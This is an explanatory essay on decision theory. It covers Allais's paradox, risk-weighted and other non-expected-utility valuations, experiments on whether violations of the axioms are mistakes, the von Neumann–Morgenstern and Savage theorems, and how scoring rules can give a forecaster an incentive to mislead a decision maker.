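| Mean–variance | 50 | 51.95 | 3.05 | 1 | B and C |
| Expected shortfall | 50 | 49 | 0 | 0 | A, then a tie |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | 50 | 49.5 | 0.6 | 1 | A and D |

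Only the risk-weighted valuation reproduces the common pattern. The mean–variance decision maker reverses it, choosing B and C, because the variance of D is so much larger than that of C. Raising her constant to 0.02 makes her choose A over B, but she still chooses C over D, and with these utilities no constant gives both A and D. Expected shortfall can't produce a strict preference for both A and D either, whatever fraction of cases it uses. Someone who makes Allais's choices cares about the shape of distributions, but variance or the worst half may still be a poor summary of what she cares about.

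Some defenders of expected utility reply that the table describes the outcomes badly. Someone who gets nothing from B knows they could have had a certain million, whereas getting nothing from D was likely all along. If getting nothing from B has its own utility, there is no contradiction. With the utilities above, that utility would have to be below −450 for A to beat B, so regret would have to lower utility by more than nine times as much as the million raises it. That is possible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the worry that such redescriptions make decision theory trivial. If outcomes can be redescribed whenever a choice conflicts with expected utility, no choice can count as evidence against it.

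Small gambles provide a second kind of evidence. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if an expected-utility maximiser would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Few people are that cautious. Someone who values money linearly and has the squared risk function also turns down the first gamble, which she values at −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5. But she accepts the second if the possible gain exceeds $3,000.

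### Preferences or mistakes

If Allais's choices reflect what she wants, an adviser should respect them. If they are slips that she would correct on reflection, a valuation fitted to them would copy her errors into the advice. Economists have tried to distinguish the two cases by showing people the axioms and asking whether they would rather change the rule or their choices.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a three-stage experiment with 110 people, mostly students. Participants first saw abstract rules, among them independence and transitivity, and decided whether to let each rule determine their choices or to choose for themselves. The experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, to check that participants were not just agreeing with whatever they were shown. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which had provoked violations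 in earlier research. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their choices, and could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or do nothing. Any of these decisions could determine what they earned.

About 85 per cent of people adopted each standard axiom, and about 10 per cent adopted each opposite. Adopting an axiom did not make people better at following it. Across the six axioms, people resolved 47 per cent of conflicts between their choices and an axiom by changing their choices and only 13 per cent by dropping the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as evidence that many violations are mistakes.

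The result is much weaker for independence, the axiom that separates expected utility from the other valuations. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way, including those from a second, online experiment with 500 people.

| Rule | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47 | 16 | 34 | 3 |
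| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 38 | 28 | 24 | 10 |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40 | 24 | 31 | 5 |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41 | 22 | 31 | 6 |

Online participants were just as willing to revise their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence. Some probably follow any rule they have already accepted.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data axiom by axiom, with tests that allow for one person supplying many of the conflicts. People revised their choices to fit the axiom more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second is a different axiom from independence. It requires that someone who picks an option from three still picks it when one of the others is removed. They found no difference for independence itself, either in the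 laboratory or online.

They then ran a new experiment with 451 people, testing only the axiom about irrelevant alternatives. People who broke the axiom after adopting it corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for people who broke its opposite after adopting that. This confirms the original finding for that axiom, though the effect is smaller. Such data are also noisy. At least 29 per cent of people must have adopted both the axiom and its opposite, since 78 per cent adopted the first and 51 per cent the second.

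Bayle and colleagues discuss two possible explanations for the null result for independence. People may reject the axiom, which would fit other experiments in which people kept their Allais-type choices after reading arguments against them. Or they may not see how the axiom applies, since it involves lotteries over lotteries. An adviser would respect the choices in the first case and explain the axiom again in the second.

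Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design to give people more chance to reject the axioms. They left out the implausible opposites, let participants revisit all their choices and not just the conflicting ones, and counted people who had never adopted an axiom. They classified a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up endorsing the axiom and following it, and as intentional if she ended up doing neither. Their main analysis covers 237 people and four axioms, or 948 cases. The participant never broke the axiom in 59 per cent of these cases, and another 16 per cent were hard to interpret. About 70 per cent of the remaining quarter were intentional violations.

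Of the four axioms, *branch independence* is the most closely related to Allais's choices. It requires that if two lotteries share a payoff with the same probability, replacing that payoff with another in both lotteries never reverses the preference between them. Such a replacement turns A and B into C and D, although the experiment used other lotteries. Only 40 per cent of participants endorsed branch independence at the start, and 91 per cent of its interpretable violations were intentional.

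That figure drops to 63 per cent if only people who endorsed the axiom at the start are included, as in the earlier experiment, and the shares for the other three axioms also fall by about 30 percentage points. The classification also favours intention because participants counted as having made a mistake only if they went back and changed something. Someone who had rejected the axiom, broken it and then clicked through the last stage without thinking counted as intentional. In 71 per cent of the intentional cases, the participant had not endorsed the axiom at the start.

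Some of these violations also don't fit any valuation discussed so far. Herweg and colleagues picked lotteries that might provoke regret and showed people what each would pay on the same draw of a number. In one pair, both lotteries pay €30 with probability 0.2, but the first pays €9 with probability 0.42 and the second pays it with probability 0.38. The first is better as a distribution. But on a fifth of the draws it pays nothing while the second pays €30, and someone who dreads that comparison may choose the second. About half of the participants chose a dominated lottery of this kind at least once. When 112 other people saw the same lotteries as plain lists of payoffs and probabilities, none did.

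The predictor's forecast for each project doesn't include how the other project would have done in the same circumstances. A decision maker who wants to avoid regret has to ask for that as well.

### Complexity

A simpler explanation for some odd choices is that lotteries are hard to evaluate. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this with 100 imaginary boxes of money. In one task, 90 boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty. Under the lottery rule, the participant gets the contents of one random box. Under the "mirror" rule, she gets the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. A mirror involves no risk, so she has no reason to value it at anything but $22.50, whatever her attitude to risk.

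Across several versions of the experiment, 673 participants in all made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. They overvalued a small share of $25 and undervalued a large share, and the pattern reversed for losses. Economists usually attribute this pattern in lotteries to *probability weighting*, a transformation of probabilities like the risk function. (The squared function captures only half of the pattern for gains, since it lowers the weight of small chances too.) People who showed the pattern strongly with mirrors also tended to show it strongly with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is error due to complexity.

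Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity: comment*, blame the design instead. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other quarter mostly valued mirrors correctly, but still valued lotteries as probability weighting predicts. According to a post on the research blog Data Colada, 21 per cent of participants gave at least one incoherent answer, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments. Confusion could produce the pattern, according to the post, because someone who answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will on average overvalue a prospect worth $2.50 and undervalue one worth $22.50.

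The criticism undermines the claim that complexity explains most of the pattern, because the people who understood the task best valued lotteries differently from the riskless mirrors. Complexity could still explain part of it, since a person's errors in mirrors and in lotteries are correlated even among those who made no comprehension errors. Both sides agree that noisy answers can look like probability weighting, so an adviser who infers a risk function from a few hurried valuations may be measuring the decision maker's confusion.

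### Whether people like mixtures

The three cautious valuations all imply that she never prefers a coin toss to both of the projects it combines. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, tested this together with Allais's choices on 2,102 people. In one version, participants named the prize that would make a 90 per cent chance of winning it as good as a certain $27. They did the same for a mixture that gives $27 with probability 0.9 and the prize with probability 0.09. An expected-utility maximiser names the same prize both times. Someone who names a smaller prize for the mixture likes mixing.

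On average, people liked mixtures over much of the range of probabilities tested, and liked them more when the risky option had a low chance of winning. The Allais pattern appeared with probabilities close to Allais's own but reversed when the chance of the larger prize was low. The mean–variance decision maker also reversed the pattern, but she dislikes mixtures, so she is a poor model of these participants. Leading alternatives to expected utility do not fit this combination of results either.

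A liking for mixtures, taken at face value, would rule out every convex valuation. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, draws on an experiment with 900 people to offer another explanation, that people mix because they are wavering. Participants divided weight between two lotteries to create a mixture, and later divided weight between that mixture and one of the original lotteries. Those who had mixed because they liked the result should have put all the weight on the mixture the second time, while those who had been wavering should have leaned the same way as before.

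About half of the first answers put all the weight on one lottery. Of the rest, at least 75 per cent fitted wavering and less than 15 per cent fitted a real taste for mixtures. These shares overstate the contrast, because a much wider range of answers counts as wavering than as a taste for mixtures. But Adeney found that wavering was still more common than in random answers, and the taste for mixtures less common. (Adeney calls this taste "convex preferences", which is the opposite of a convex valuation as defined here.) The two experiments used different tasks, so wavering may not explain the earlier result, but a convex valuation remains a reasonable first guess for a cautious person.

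### Fitting a valuation to one person

None of these averages identifies a particular decision maker's valuation. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in participants' answers came from real differences in preferences and the rest from noise. The most common combination of attitudes accounted for only 15 per cent of observations. To advise one person, it is better to ask about her preferences than to use a risk function estimated from a population.

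A sensible procedure would begin by finding the chance of success at which she considers the two projects equally good. The next step is to ask how much she values a coin toss between them at that chance. Under expected utility, she would value it the same as the steady project. Allais's choices then help to distinguish the risk-weighted valuation from the others. She should answer each question again on another day, because a single answer may be a mistake, and she should see the likely payoffs in more than one format. If her answers conflict, she can look at where they differ and decide what to change. Her final answers are the best available evidence of her valuation, though it is hard to tell whether someone changed an answer because they noticed a mistake or because they gave in to a persuasive adviser.

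This procedure can establish how she chooses and which choices she stands by, but not how she ought to choose. A majority could be wrong to endorse independence, and someone who has calmly rejected it for years could be irrational. Whether a rational agent must satisfy the axiom depends on arguments about what follows from violating it.

She can calculate how much she would lose from a wrong guess about her valuation. If she maximises expected utility and her adviser treats her as risk-weighted, she gets the steady project and loses 10. If she has the risk-weighted valuation and the adviser assumes expected utility, she gets a project she values at 36 instead of one she values at 50. If she cares about the worst half of the outcomes, she loses 30 from the same error.

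## Deciding whether to maximise expected utility

A decision maker may still prefer the steady project, with 50 units of utility, to one with an expected 60 after thinking it over, and may wonder whether she is making a mistake. The best-known argument that she is mistaken rests on a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms ranks outcome distributions by expected utility. If rationality requires all four axioms, it also requires her to maximise expected utility.

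### The axioms and the theorem

The axioms concern preferences between outcome distributions, here called L, M and N. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states them roughly as follows.

- *Completeness.* She finds L at least as good as M, or M at least as good as L, or both.
- *Transitivity.* If she finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then she finds L at least as good as N.
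- *Continuity.* If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence.* L is at least as good as M if and only if a mixture of L with N is at least as good as a mixture of M with N in the same proportion.

The proof turns every distribution into a chance of the best outcome. Suppose the outcomes are 0, 50 and 100, and she prefers more to less. Independence implies that when the only possible outcomes are 0 and 100, she prefers a higher chance of 100. By continuity, she finds some chance of 100, say one half, exactly as good as a certain 50.

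She can now value the coin toss between the two projects, which pays 100 with probability 0.3, 50 with probability 0.5 and nothing with probability 0.2. She finds 50 and an even chance of 100 or nothing equally good, so by independence, replacing the 50 with that chance gives a distribution as good as the original. The new distribution pays 100 with probability 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 and nothing otherwise.

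The same procedure works for any distribution. Let u(o) be the chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, that she finds exactly as good as outcome o. Once she has replaced every outcome in this way, her chance of the best outcome is

p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

which is the formula for expected utility. Since she prefers a higher chance to a lower one, transitivity implies that she ranks the original distributions by this number.

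Independence matters most in the replacement step, which is where a shape-dependent valuation violates it. The risk-weighted decision maker finds a certain 50 as good as a 71 per cent chance of 100. If she replaces the 50 in the coin toss with that gamble, she has a 65 per cent chance of 100 overall, which she values at 42.7. But she values the original toss at only 36.5. Part of the appeal of a certain 50 is its certainty, which is lost when the 50 is only one possible result of a toss.

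The other three axioms, completeness, transitivity and continuity, have critics too, but their objections don't help her choose between the two projects. Completeness is doubtful in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where some people can't say whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. Continuity fails if some outcome is infinitely good. The three shape-dependent valuations violate only independence. They satisfy completeness and transitivity because they give every distribution a number, and they satisfy continuity because that number never jumps as the probabilities change.

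Leonard Savage proved a more ambitious theorem in 1954, in which a person's preferences determine her probabilities as well as her utilities. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), someone who satisfies Savage's axioms behaves as if she had both, and need not be aware of either. A decision maker who adopts a predictor's probabilities can use the simpler theorem. As Johanna Thoma points out in a survey of decision theory, the simpler theorem works for any kind of probability, as long as the probabilities are available from the start.

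How much the theorem proves depends on what utility is. On one view, which Thoma calls constructivist, utilities are only a convenient way to describe preferences. Someone who violates independence has no utilities to average, and "maximise expected utility" means "satisfy the axioms". On the realist view, utilities measure something like the strength of a person's desires, and she has them whatever she chooses. She can ask why she should rank actions by the average and not by some other function of the same utilities. The example of the two projects gives payoffs in utility, so it makes sense for a risk-weighted decision maker only on this view.

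### Only one branch will happen

The case for independence starts from the fact that only one part of a mixture can occur. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, because she can wear them together. But nobody gets both results of a coin toss, so it is hard to see how one result could make the other more or less valuable. In Thoma's example, someone is due to play a game this evening for a chance to win beer. If she prefers a 10 per cent chance of a pitcher to a 20 per cent chance of a pint, she should still prefer it when the game might be called off, because her preference matters only if she gets to play.

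The same reasoning rules out Allais's choices. Suppose that one of 100 tickets is drawn to determine the payoff, and that the two lotteries in each choice pay the same amount on tickets 1 to 89. On the other 11 tickets, both choices offer the same trade. The riskier lottery pays $5 million instead of $1 million on tickets 90 to 99, and nothing instead of $1 million on ticket 100. Someone who chooses A over B and D over C refuses this trade in the first choice but accepts it in the second.

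Allais knew this and still thought the choices were rational. In *The Allais paradox*, Mongin (2019) emphasises that Allais presented them as an argument about how a rational person would choose, although economists later treated them mainly as evidence about how real people choose. Buchak has developed the most detailed modern defence of the view that the choices are rational. In her risk-weighted theory, people's preferences depend on their attitudes to risk as well as their utilities and probabilities, so the value an outcome adds to a gamble depends on its rank among the possible outcomes.

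The squared risk function shows how this produces Allais's choices. As before, let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 50 and 100. The table shows what she gains and loses by taking the riskier lottery.

| | Expected utility, either choice | Risk-weighted, B instead of A | Risk-weighted, D instead of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from tickets 90 to 99 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from ticket 100 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.105 |

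If she takes B, only ticket 100 pays nothing, and its 1 per cent chance gets a weight of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. If she takes D, 89 other tickets also pay nothing, so losing on ticket 100 only lowers her chance of a prize from 11 to 10 per cent, which has a weight of 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021. The possible gain is worth the same to her in both choices, but the possible loss matters almost ten times as much in the first.

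Thoma describes such people as "globally sensitive", Buchak's term for those who care about features that only a combination of outcomes can have. Certainty is one such feature, because if A guarantees a million, the guarantee is a property of all the tickets together rather than of any one ticket. The psychologist Lola Lopes has suggested that a person may also reasonably weigh variance, skewness and the probability of a loss.

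Savage and the philosopher John Broome reply that her reasons for choosing one action over another must come from the states in which the two actions have different results. Broome adds that if rationality is about taking the means to one's ends, every reason for an act must come from what it would be like to have done it in each possible state. He acknowledges that the first argument assumes that reasons can be divided up state by state, which Buchak denies.

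The shoe comparison shows that outcomes in different states cannot interact once one of them has happened. It doesn't follow that she should ignore how they are related when she chooses, because she is choosing the whole distribution. But nobody experiences the spread of a distribution. Once the ticket is drawn, she has a sum of money and perhaps some feelings about it. No further axiom settles whether anything else matters. Someone who thinks that only the money and the feelings can matter should accept independence, but someone who thinks that a guarantee is worth having in itself has no reason to.

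### Valuations as estimates

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has tried to settle the question differently. He argues that if utility captures everything a person cares about, she would ideally choose the action that will in fact bring the most utility. She doesn't know which action that is, so she should go by her best estimate of each action's utility, and the best estimate of an unknown quantity is its expected value.

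In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak sets out the argument using a fair coin and three actions. One pays 100 on heads, another pays 100 on tails, and the third pays 50 either way, like the steady project. An expected-utility maximiser values all three at 50. A decision maker with the squared risk function values them at 25, 25 and 50. The table shows the sum of squared errors when these values are treated as estimates of what each action will pay.

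| | Squared errors if heads | Squared errors if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of 50, 50 and 50 | 2,500 + 2,500 + 0 = 5,000 | 2,500 + 2,500 + 0 = 5,000 |
| Estimates of 25, 25 and 50 | 5,625 + 625 + 0 = 6,250 | 625 + 5,625 + 0 = 6,250 |

The risk-weighted estimates are further from the truth whether the coin lands heads or tails. Pettigrew proves more generally that, for anyone who does not maximise expected utility, some set of expected utilities is closer to the truth in every state than their own estimates.

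Buchak answers that the sum counts all errors equally, whereas the risk-weighted decision maker cares more about being accurate about bad results than about good ones. She also holds that a valuation is a way to rank actions, not an estimate, and the argument does not show that anyone will choose a worse action. In the example, the decision maker picks the certain 50, and neither bet beats that in every state.

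The second reply is stronger. A risk-weighted decision maker can agree that the bold project will pay 60 on average, and use that figure whenever she needs an estimate, for example in a budget. When she values the project at 36, she is judging it as good as a certain payment of 36, and no outcome could prove that comparison inaccurate. Buchak concedes that her theory has a drawback, since it rules out the simple picture in which a person chooses by estimating, as accurately as possible, how much each action will bring.

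### Putting more into the outcomes

Defenders of expected utility can also accept choices like Allais's and argue that these choices do not violate independence. Thoma illustrates the method with a case from the economist Mark Machina. Someone has a 99 per cent chance of a trip to Venice. If she misses out, she can either watch a film about Venice or sit at home bored. Normally she would prefer the film, but after missing the trip she would find it painful and would rather stay at home. Described fully, the outcome is "watching a film about Venice after nearly going there", which is worse than just watching the film. She can give it a lower utility, so her preference need not violate independence, even though it seems to when the outcome is described only as watching the film.

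Fairness works in the same way. A mother with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. Expected utility can't rank the toss above both options it combines, but "Ann gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the treat because her mother chose her". If fairness matters to the mother, the first has higher utility.

Regret would have to be extreme to explain why people choose A over B in Allais's first choice. A preference for security explains it more easily. B has an expected utility of 54.5 for someone who values a million won by luck at 50. She will choose A if a million she was always certain to receive is worth more than 54.5 to her. C and D offer no such guarantee, so she still prefers D to C.

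If she can describe outcomes in any way she likes, however, she can never violate an axiom. Thoma shows this with someone who prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. These preferences violate transitivity unless "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" count as different outcomes. Buchak adds that with such finely divided outcomes, an observer could attribute any probabilities to the decision-maker. The observer could then not even tell from her choices whether she believed the predictor.

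Philosophers have proposed several limits on when two outcomes count as different. Broome would distinguish two outcomes only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. Philip Pettit would distinguish them only if they differ in some quality the decision-maker cares about, and there must be evidence that she cares about it beyond her preferences between outcomes. James Dreier's rule is more permissive and requires only that she strictly prefer one of them in some circumstances. All three rules allow disappointment to count in the Venice case. Under all three, the axioms alone no longer define rationality, since something else has to determine which outcomes are the same.

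Allais's choices are harder to accommodate. Thoma cites Michael Weber's argument that neither disappointment nor regret removes the conflict. A calm person might expect to feel neither and still want the guaranteed million. She could count the guarantee itself as part of the outcome, but completeness and independence would then require her to have preferences between all mixtures of such outcomes, including contradictory ones such as a 10 per cent chance of "a million that she was always certain to receive". Broome calls preferences of this sort impractical. Thoma's example is a choice between an orange and "an apple when the alternative is a banana", which nobody could face.

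The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that critics treat a list of money prizes as the natural description of the outcomes and anything more as a trick, although few people care only about material goods. This is a fair defence in the Venice case, where most people would mention the disappointment without being asked. It is less convincing when the only evidence for the extra feature is the choice it is meant to explain.

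Pettigrew has a more general method that turns any risk-weighted decision maker into an expected-utility maximiser. Each outcome's new utility is the amount it adds to the action's risk-weighted value, divided by the outcome's probability. The bold project's success adds 0.36 × 100 = 36, so "100 from the bold project" gets a new utility of 36/0.6 = 60. Failure keeps a utility of 0, so the new expected utility is 0.6 × 60 = 36, which equals the project's risk-weighted value.

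Buchak shows that the new utilities don't correspond to anything the decision maker wants. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so she could add 100 to every original utility without changing any of her choices. Failure then has an original utility of 100, and since the worst 40 per cent of cases have a total weight of 0.64, its new utility is 0.64 × 100/0.4 = 160. The new utility of success is 0.36 × 200/0.6 = 120. Adding 100 therefore reverses the order of the new utilities, putting failure above success, although both original scales represent the same preferences. Buchak concludes that the new utilities mix up how much she values an outcome with how she feels about risk.

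The method also does not simplify her dealings with the predictor. If the forecast chance of success is P, the new utility of success is 100P, which changes with every forecast. Her valuation is still 100P², which is not linear in the probability, so payment rules that rely on linearity will still not suit her. Regret about passing up a certain million, by contrast, depends on which other option she had, so within a given choice she can assign it a fixed utility and maximise expected utility as usual. For practical purposes, she should add a feature to the outcomes if its utility stays the same when the forecast changes.

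### Many small decisions

The long-run argument is older than the axioms and doesn't depend on them. Suppose she faces 100 choices between a steady and a bold project, and the bold projects succeed or fail independently. If she always chooses the steady project, she gets 5,000. If she always chooses the bold one, she gets 6,000 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 2,400), or about 490. She ends up with less than 5,000 only if fewer than 50 projects succeed, which has a probability of about 1.7 per cent. If she chooses only once, the bold project has a 40 per cent chance of doing worse than the steady one.

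The law of large numbers explains the improvement. The mean of the total payoff grows in proportion to the number of projects, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. The average payoff per project therefore has a standard deviation of 49 for one project, 4.9 for a hundred and 0.49 for ten thousand. Over many projects, someone who ranks them by their mean will almost certainly end up ahead of someone whose ranking gives up a higher mean.

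The argument works only if utilities from different projects add up to something worth having. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument lost some of its popularity when the realist view of utility did. If utilities only describe preferences between gambles, a total of 6,000 has no meaning of its own.

Even for a realist, the argument is weaker than it seems, because most other valuations also favour the bold projects when she values all 100 together. The middle columns of the table assume that she commits to all 100 at once.

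| Valuation | 100 steady projects | 100 independent bold projects | 100 bold projects that all succeed or all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 5,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Mean–variance | 5,000 | 3,600 | −234,000 |
| Expected shortfall | 5,000 | about 5,610 | 2,000 |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | 5,000 | about 5,720 | 3,600 |

Expected shortfall and the risk-weighted valuation both reject one bold project and accept a hundred independent ones. So does the cautious expected-utility maximiser who values money by its square root. The mean–variance valuation is the exception. Independent variances add up just as means do, so every further project is worth another 36, and no number of them will change her mind. (The absurd figure in the last column arises because the variance grows with the square of the stakes. A constant of 0.01 that suits one project is far too large for a gamble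 on 10,000.)

The long run therefore gives her a reason to consider small risks together, whatever her valuation. Suppose a risk-weighted decision maker already has 99 independent bold projects. A hundredth would add about 58.6 to the value of the set, whereas a bold project on its own is worth 36, so she should choose the hundredth bold project over a steady one. If she judged each project in isolation, she would refuse all 100 bold projects and end up with a result she considers worse.

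An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem, because a bold project adds 60 whatever else she has. The philosopher Rachael Briggs has argued that without such stable values, risk-weighted decision makers lose a useful way to simplify their choices. Buchak accepts that this is a practical drawback, but thinks they can still simplify their problems in natural ways. For a decision maker with a predictor, a forecast for the two projects alone may not be enough, because she may also need to know how they relate to the other risks she faces.

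Taking on many projects may not make a low total unlikely if the same cause affects them all. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and bold projects succeed 75 per cent of the time in a strong economy and 45 per cent of the time in a weak one. Each project still has a 60 per cent chance of success, and the mean for 100 of them is still 6,000. But in a weak economy the mean is only 4,500, and her overall chance of getting less than 5,000 is about 41 per cent. That chance is no better than with a single project, and adding more projects would not lower it.

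The predictor can be a shared cause too. If it is overconfident, so that projects with a forecast of 60 per cent succeed only 45 per cent of the time, its errors won't cancel out. Over a hundred choices, following its forecasts will more likely than not leave her with less than the steady projects would have, and over many more choices it almost certainly will. She must also be able to continue after a failure. If one failure would bankrupt the company, she can expect an average of only 1.5 successes before that happens, even if the true success rate is 60 per cent. An expected-utility maximiser would account for this by including the lost future projects in the utility of failure.

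The law of large numbers gives no reason to maximise expected utility in a single large decision. A company that stakes its existence on one plant may not survive, even if it would have done well on average over a hundred such bets. A decision-maker can still maximise expected utility in that case, but her reason has to be that she accepts the independence axiom.

### Dominated actions

People often defend maximising expected utility on the grounds that it guarantees coherence. One action *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some set of states with positive probability. A person who chooses a dominated action gives up a chance of doing better by her own standards and gets nothing in return. Maximising expected utility rules this out when there are finitely many outcomes, because the dominating action always has a higher expected utility.

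The guarantee can fail in Savage's theory, which assumes infinitely many states and gives a probability to every set of them. Suppose someone picks a whole number so that each number has probability zero, although some number is certain to come up. Savage's axioms allow this because they do not require *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities.

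An improved version of the steady project pays 50 + 1/n if the number is n, so it pays more whichever number comes up. The first thousand numbers together have a probability of zero, so the improvement there adds nothing to expected utility. On all the other numbers, the improvement is smaller than 1/1,000, so expected utility rises by less than 1/1,000. The same argument works with the first million numbers, or the first billion, so expected utility does not rise at all. Both projects have an expected utility of exactly 50, and an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to choose the better one.

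Wakker (1993) gave an early example of such a tie in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*. In 2026, Shuo Li and Jingni Yang proved that if payoffs can take any value in some interval, every preference that satisfies Savage's axioms has ties of this kind. Li explains the proof in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima*. For state spaces too large to list as a sequence, the proof also relies on the axiom of constructibility, an extra assumption from set theory.

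The result shows that Savage's axioms are not enough to rule out dominated choices, but Li says it does not show that expected utility is wrong. An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers the dominated action, and can be indifferent between it and the better one only when there are infinitely many possible payoffs. Wakker had already shown that strict dominance holds for actions with finitely many outcomes, which covers the two projects and any forecast that a predictor could write out as a list.

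*Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) lists several ways to restore the guarantee in the infinite case: countable additivity, an explicit dominance axiom, and restrictions on the actions, the outcomes or the states. Each must be added to Savage's axioms. Countable additivity is standard in most of probability theory, but Liu explains in *Countable additivity, idealization, and conceptual realism* that Savage did not require it because he wanted every set of states to have a probability. No countably additive measure extends ordinary length to every set of points on a line.

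The shape-dependent valuations don't break the tie in this example either. The improved project has no variance, and its chance of exceeding 50 by any fixed amount is zero, so the mean–variance valuation, expected shortfall and risk-weighted expected utility all value it at 50 as well. A decision maker who worries about such ties needs an extra assumption about probability or dominance, whichever valuation she uses.

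## Paying a predictor when expected utility is the goal

A decision maker who wants to maximize expected utility still has to find out which action does so, and the predictor will help her only if honest forecasts earn it the most. The Brier rule rewards honesty if she has already committed to an action. If she uses the forecasts to choose the action, the same rule gives the predictor a reason to mislead her.

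### How a scoring rule steers the decision

Suppose she asks for a forecast of each project, takes the one with the higher expected utility, and pays the predictor the Brier score of its forecast for that project. If the predictor honestly gives the bold project a 60 per cent chance of success, she takes it, and the predictor expects to earn 0.52. If the predictor reports 40 per cent instead, the bold project seems worth only 40, so she takes the steady one, and the predictor earns 1 for correctly forecasting that it is certain to yield 50. She loses 10 in expected utility and never discovers the lie, because she never sees how the bold project would have gone.

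A false forecast lowers the predictor's expected score only if the decision-maker takes the project it describes. The predictor can therefore steer her towards the most predictable project by making falsely bad forecasts for the others. In an extreme case from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the best action makes every outcome equally likely and another action is certain to end badly. With ten possible outcomes, an honest forecast earns 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

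Hudson describes how this could happen in a hospital. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. The hospital asks for predictions of both risks and provides the care if it seems to help. Death without care is easier to predict than survival with it (the Brier scores are 0.82 and 0.68), so the predictor scores best by truthfully reporting a 90 per cent risk without care and falsely reporting a higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds the care, so it can check only the accurate prediction.

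She might try to deduct the predictor's bias from the payment, as Boutilier does with a commission. She could subtract from each payment the score an honest predictor would expect, which she can calculate from the report. Honest forecasts then earn zero on average for every project, but the predictor can gain by making outcomes look less predictable than they are. Its best report on the steady project gives only a two-thirds chance of a payoff of 50 and earns 0.33, while its best on the bold project earns 0.09. She therefore gets a false forecast and still ends up with the steady project. Boutilier's deduction works because it depends on the decision and not on the forecast.

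Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that she cannot solve the problem by choosing a better scoring rule of the same kind. They considered a single predictor and a decision maker who always takes the action she most prefers according to the forecasts. They showed that no *symmetric* scoring rule, meaning one whose payments stay the same if the outcomes swap labels, gives the predictor a strict incentive both to lead her to the best action and to forecast that action honestly.

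Two outcomes, success and failure, are enough to show why. Under a symmetric rule, an honest forecast of a 20 per cent chance of success has the same expected score as an honest forecast of 80 per cent, because swapping the outcomes' labels turns one into the other. For only honest forecasts to be optimal, the expected score must also be strictly convex in the chance of success, so it is lower at 50 per cent than at 20 or 80. The predictor therefore expects to earn more from a project with a 20 per cent chance of success than from one with a 50 per cent chance. It can make the decision maker take the worse project by forecasting a chance of less than 20 per cent for the better one.

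She can avoid this result only by giving up one of its conditions. She could choose partly at random, so that each forecast has some chance of being tested, or make several predictors compete. If she wants to keep one predictor and always take the best action, she has to give up symmetry and pay the predictor more for outcomes she prefers.

### Paying a share of the utility

The simplest payment of this kind is a fixed share of the utility she obtains. With a share of 1 per cent, the predictor expects 0.60 from the bold project and 0.50 from the steady one, so it recommends the bold one, and she does not need a forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to a firm giving a consultant some of its shares before asking for advice on strategy.

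A share also gives the predictor a reason to do research. In the earlier example, a forecast based on the plans raised the decision's expected utility by 2.5. A predictor with a 1 per cent share gains 0.025 from this, so it will study the plans if doing so costs it less than 0.025. A larger share therefore leads the predictor to do more research.

But she can't plan much from a recommendation alone. A company's board would also want to know how much to expect from the project and how likely it is to get nothing. If she pays the 1 per cent share and adds the Brier score for the forecast of the recommended project, the bold project earns the predictor 0.60 + 0.52 = 1.12 and the steady one 0.50 + 1 = 1.50, so the predictor again has a reason to steer her to the steady project. If she adds only a tenth of the Brier score, the totals are 0.652 and 0.60, and the predictor recommends the bold project.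 But if the bold project's chance of success were 51 per cent, the totals would be 0.56 and 0.60, and the predictor would recommend the steady project although it is slightly worse.

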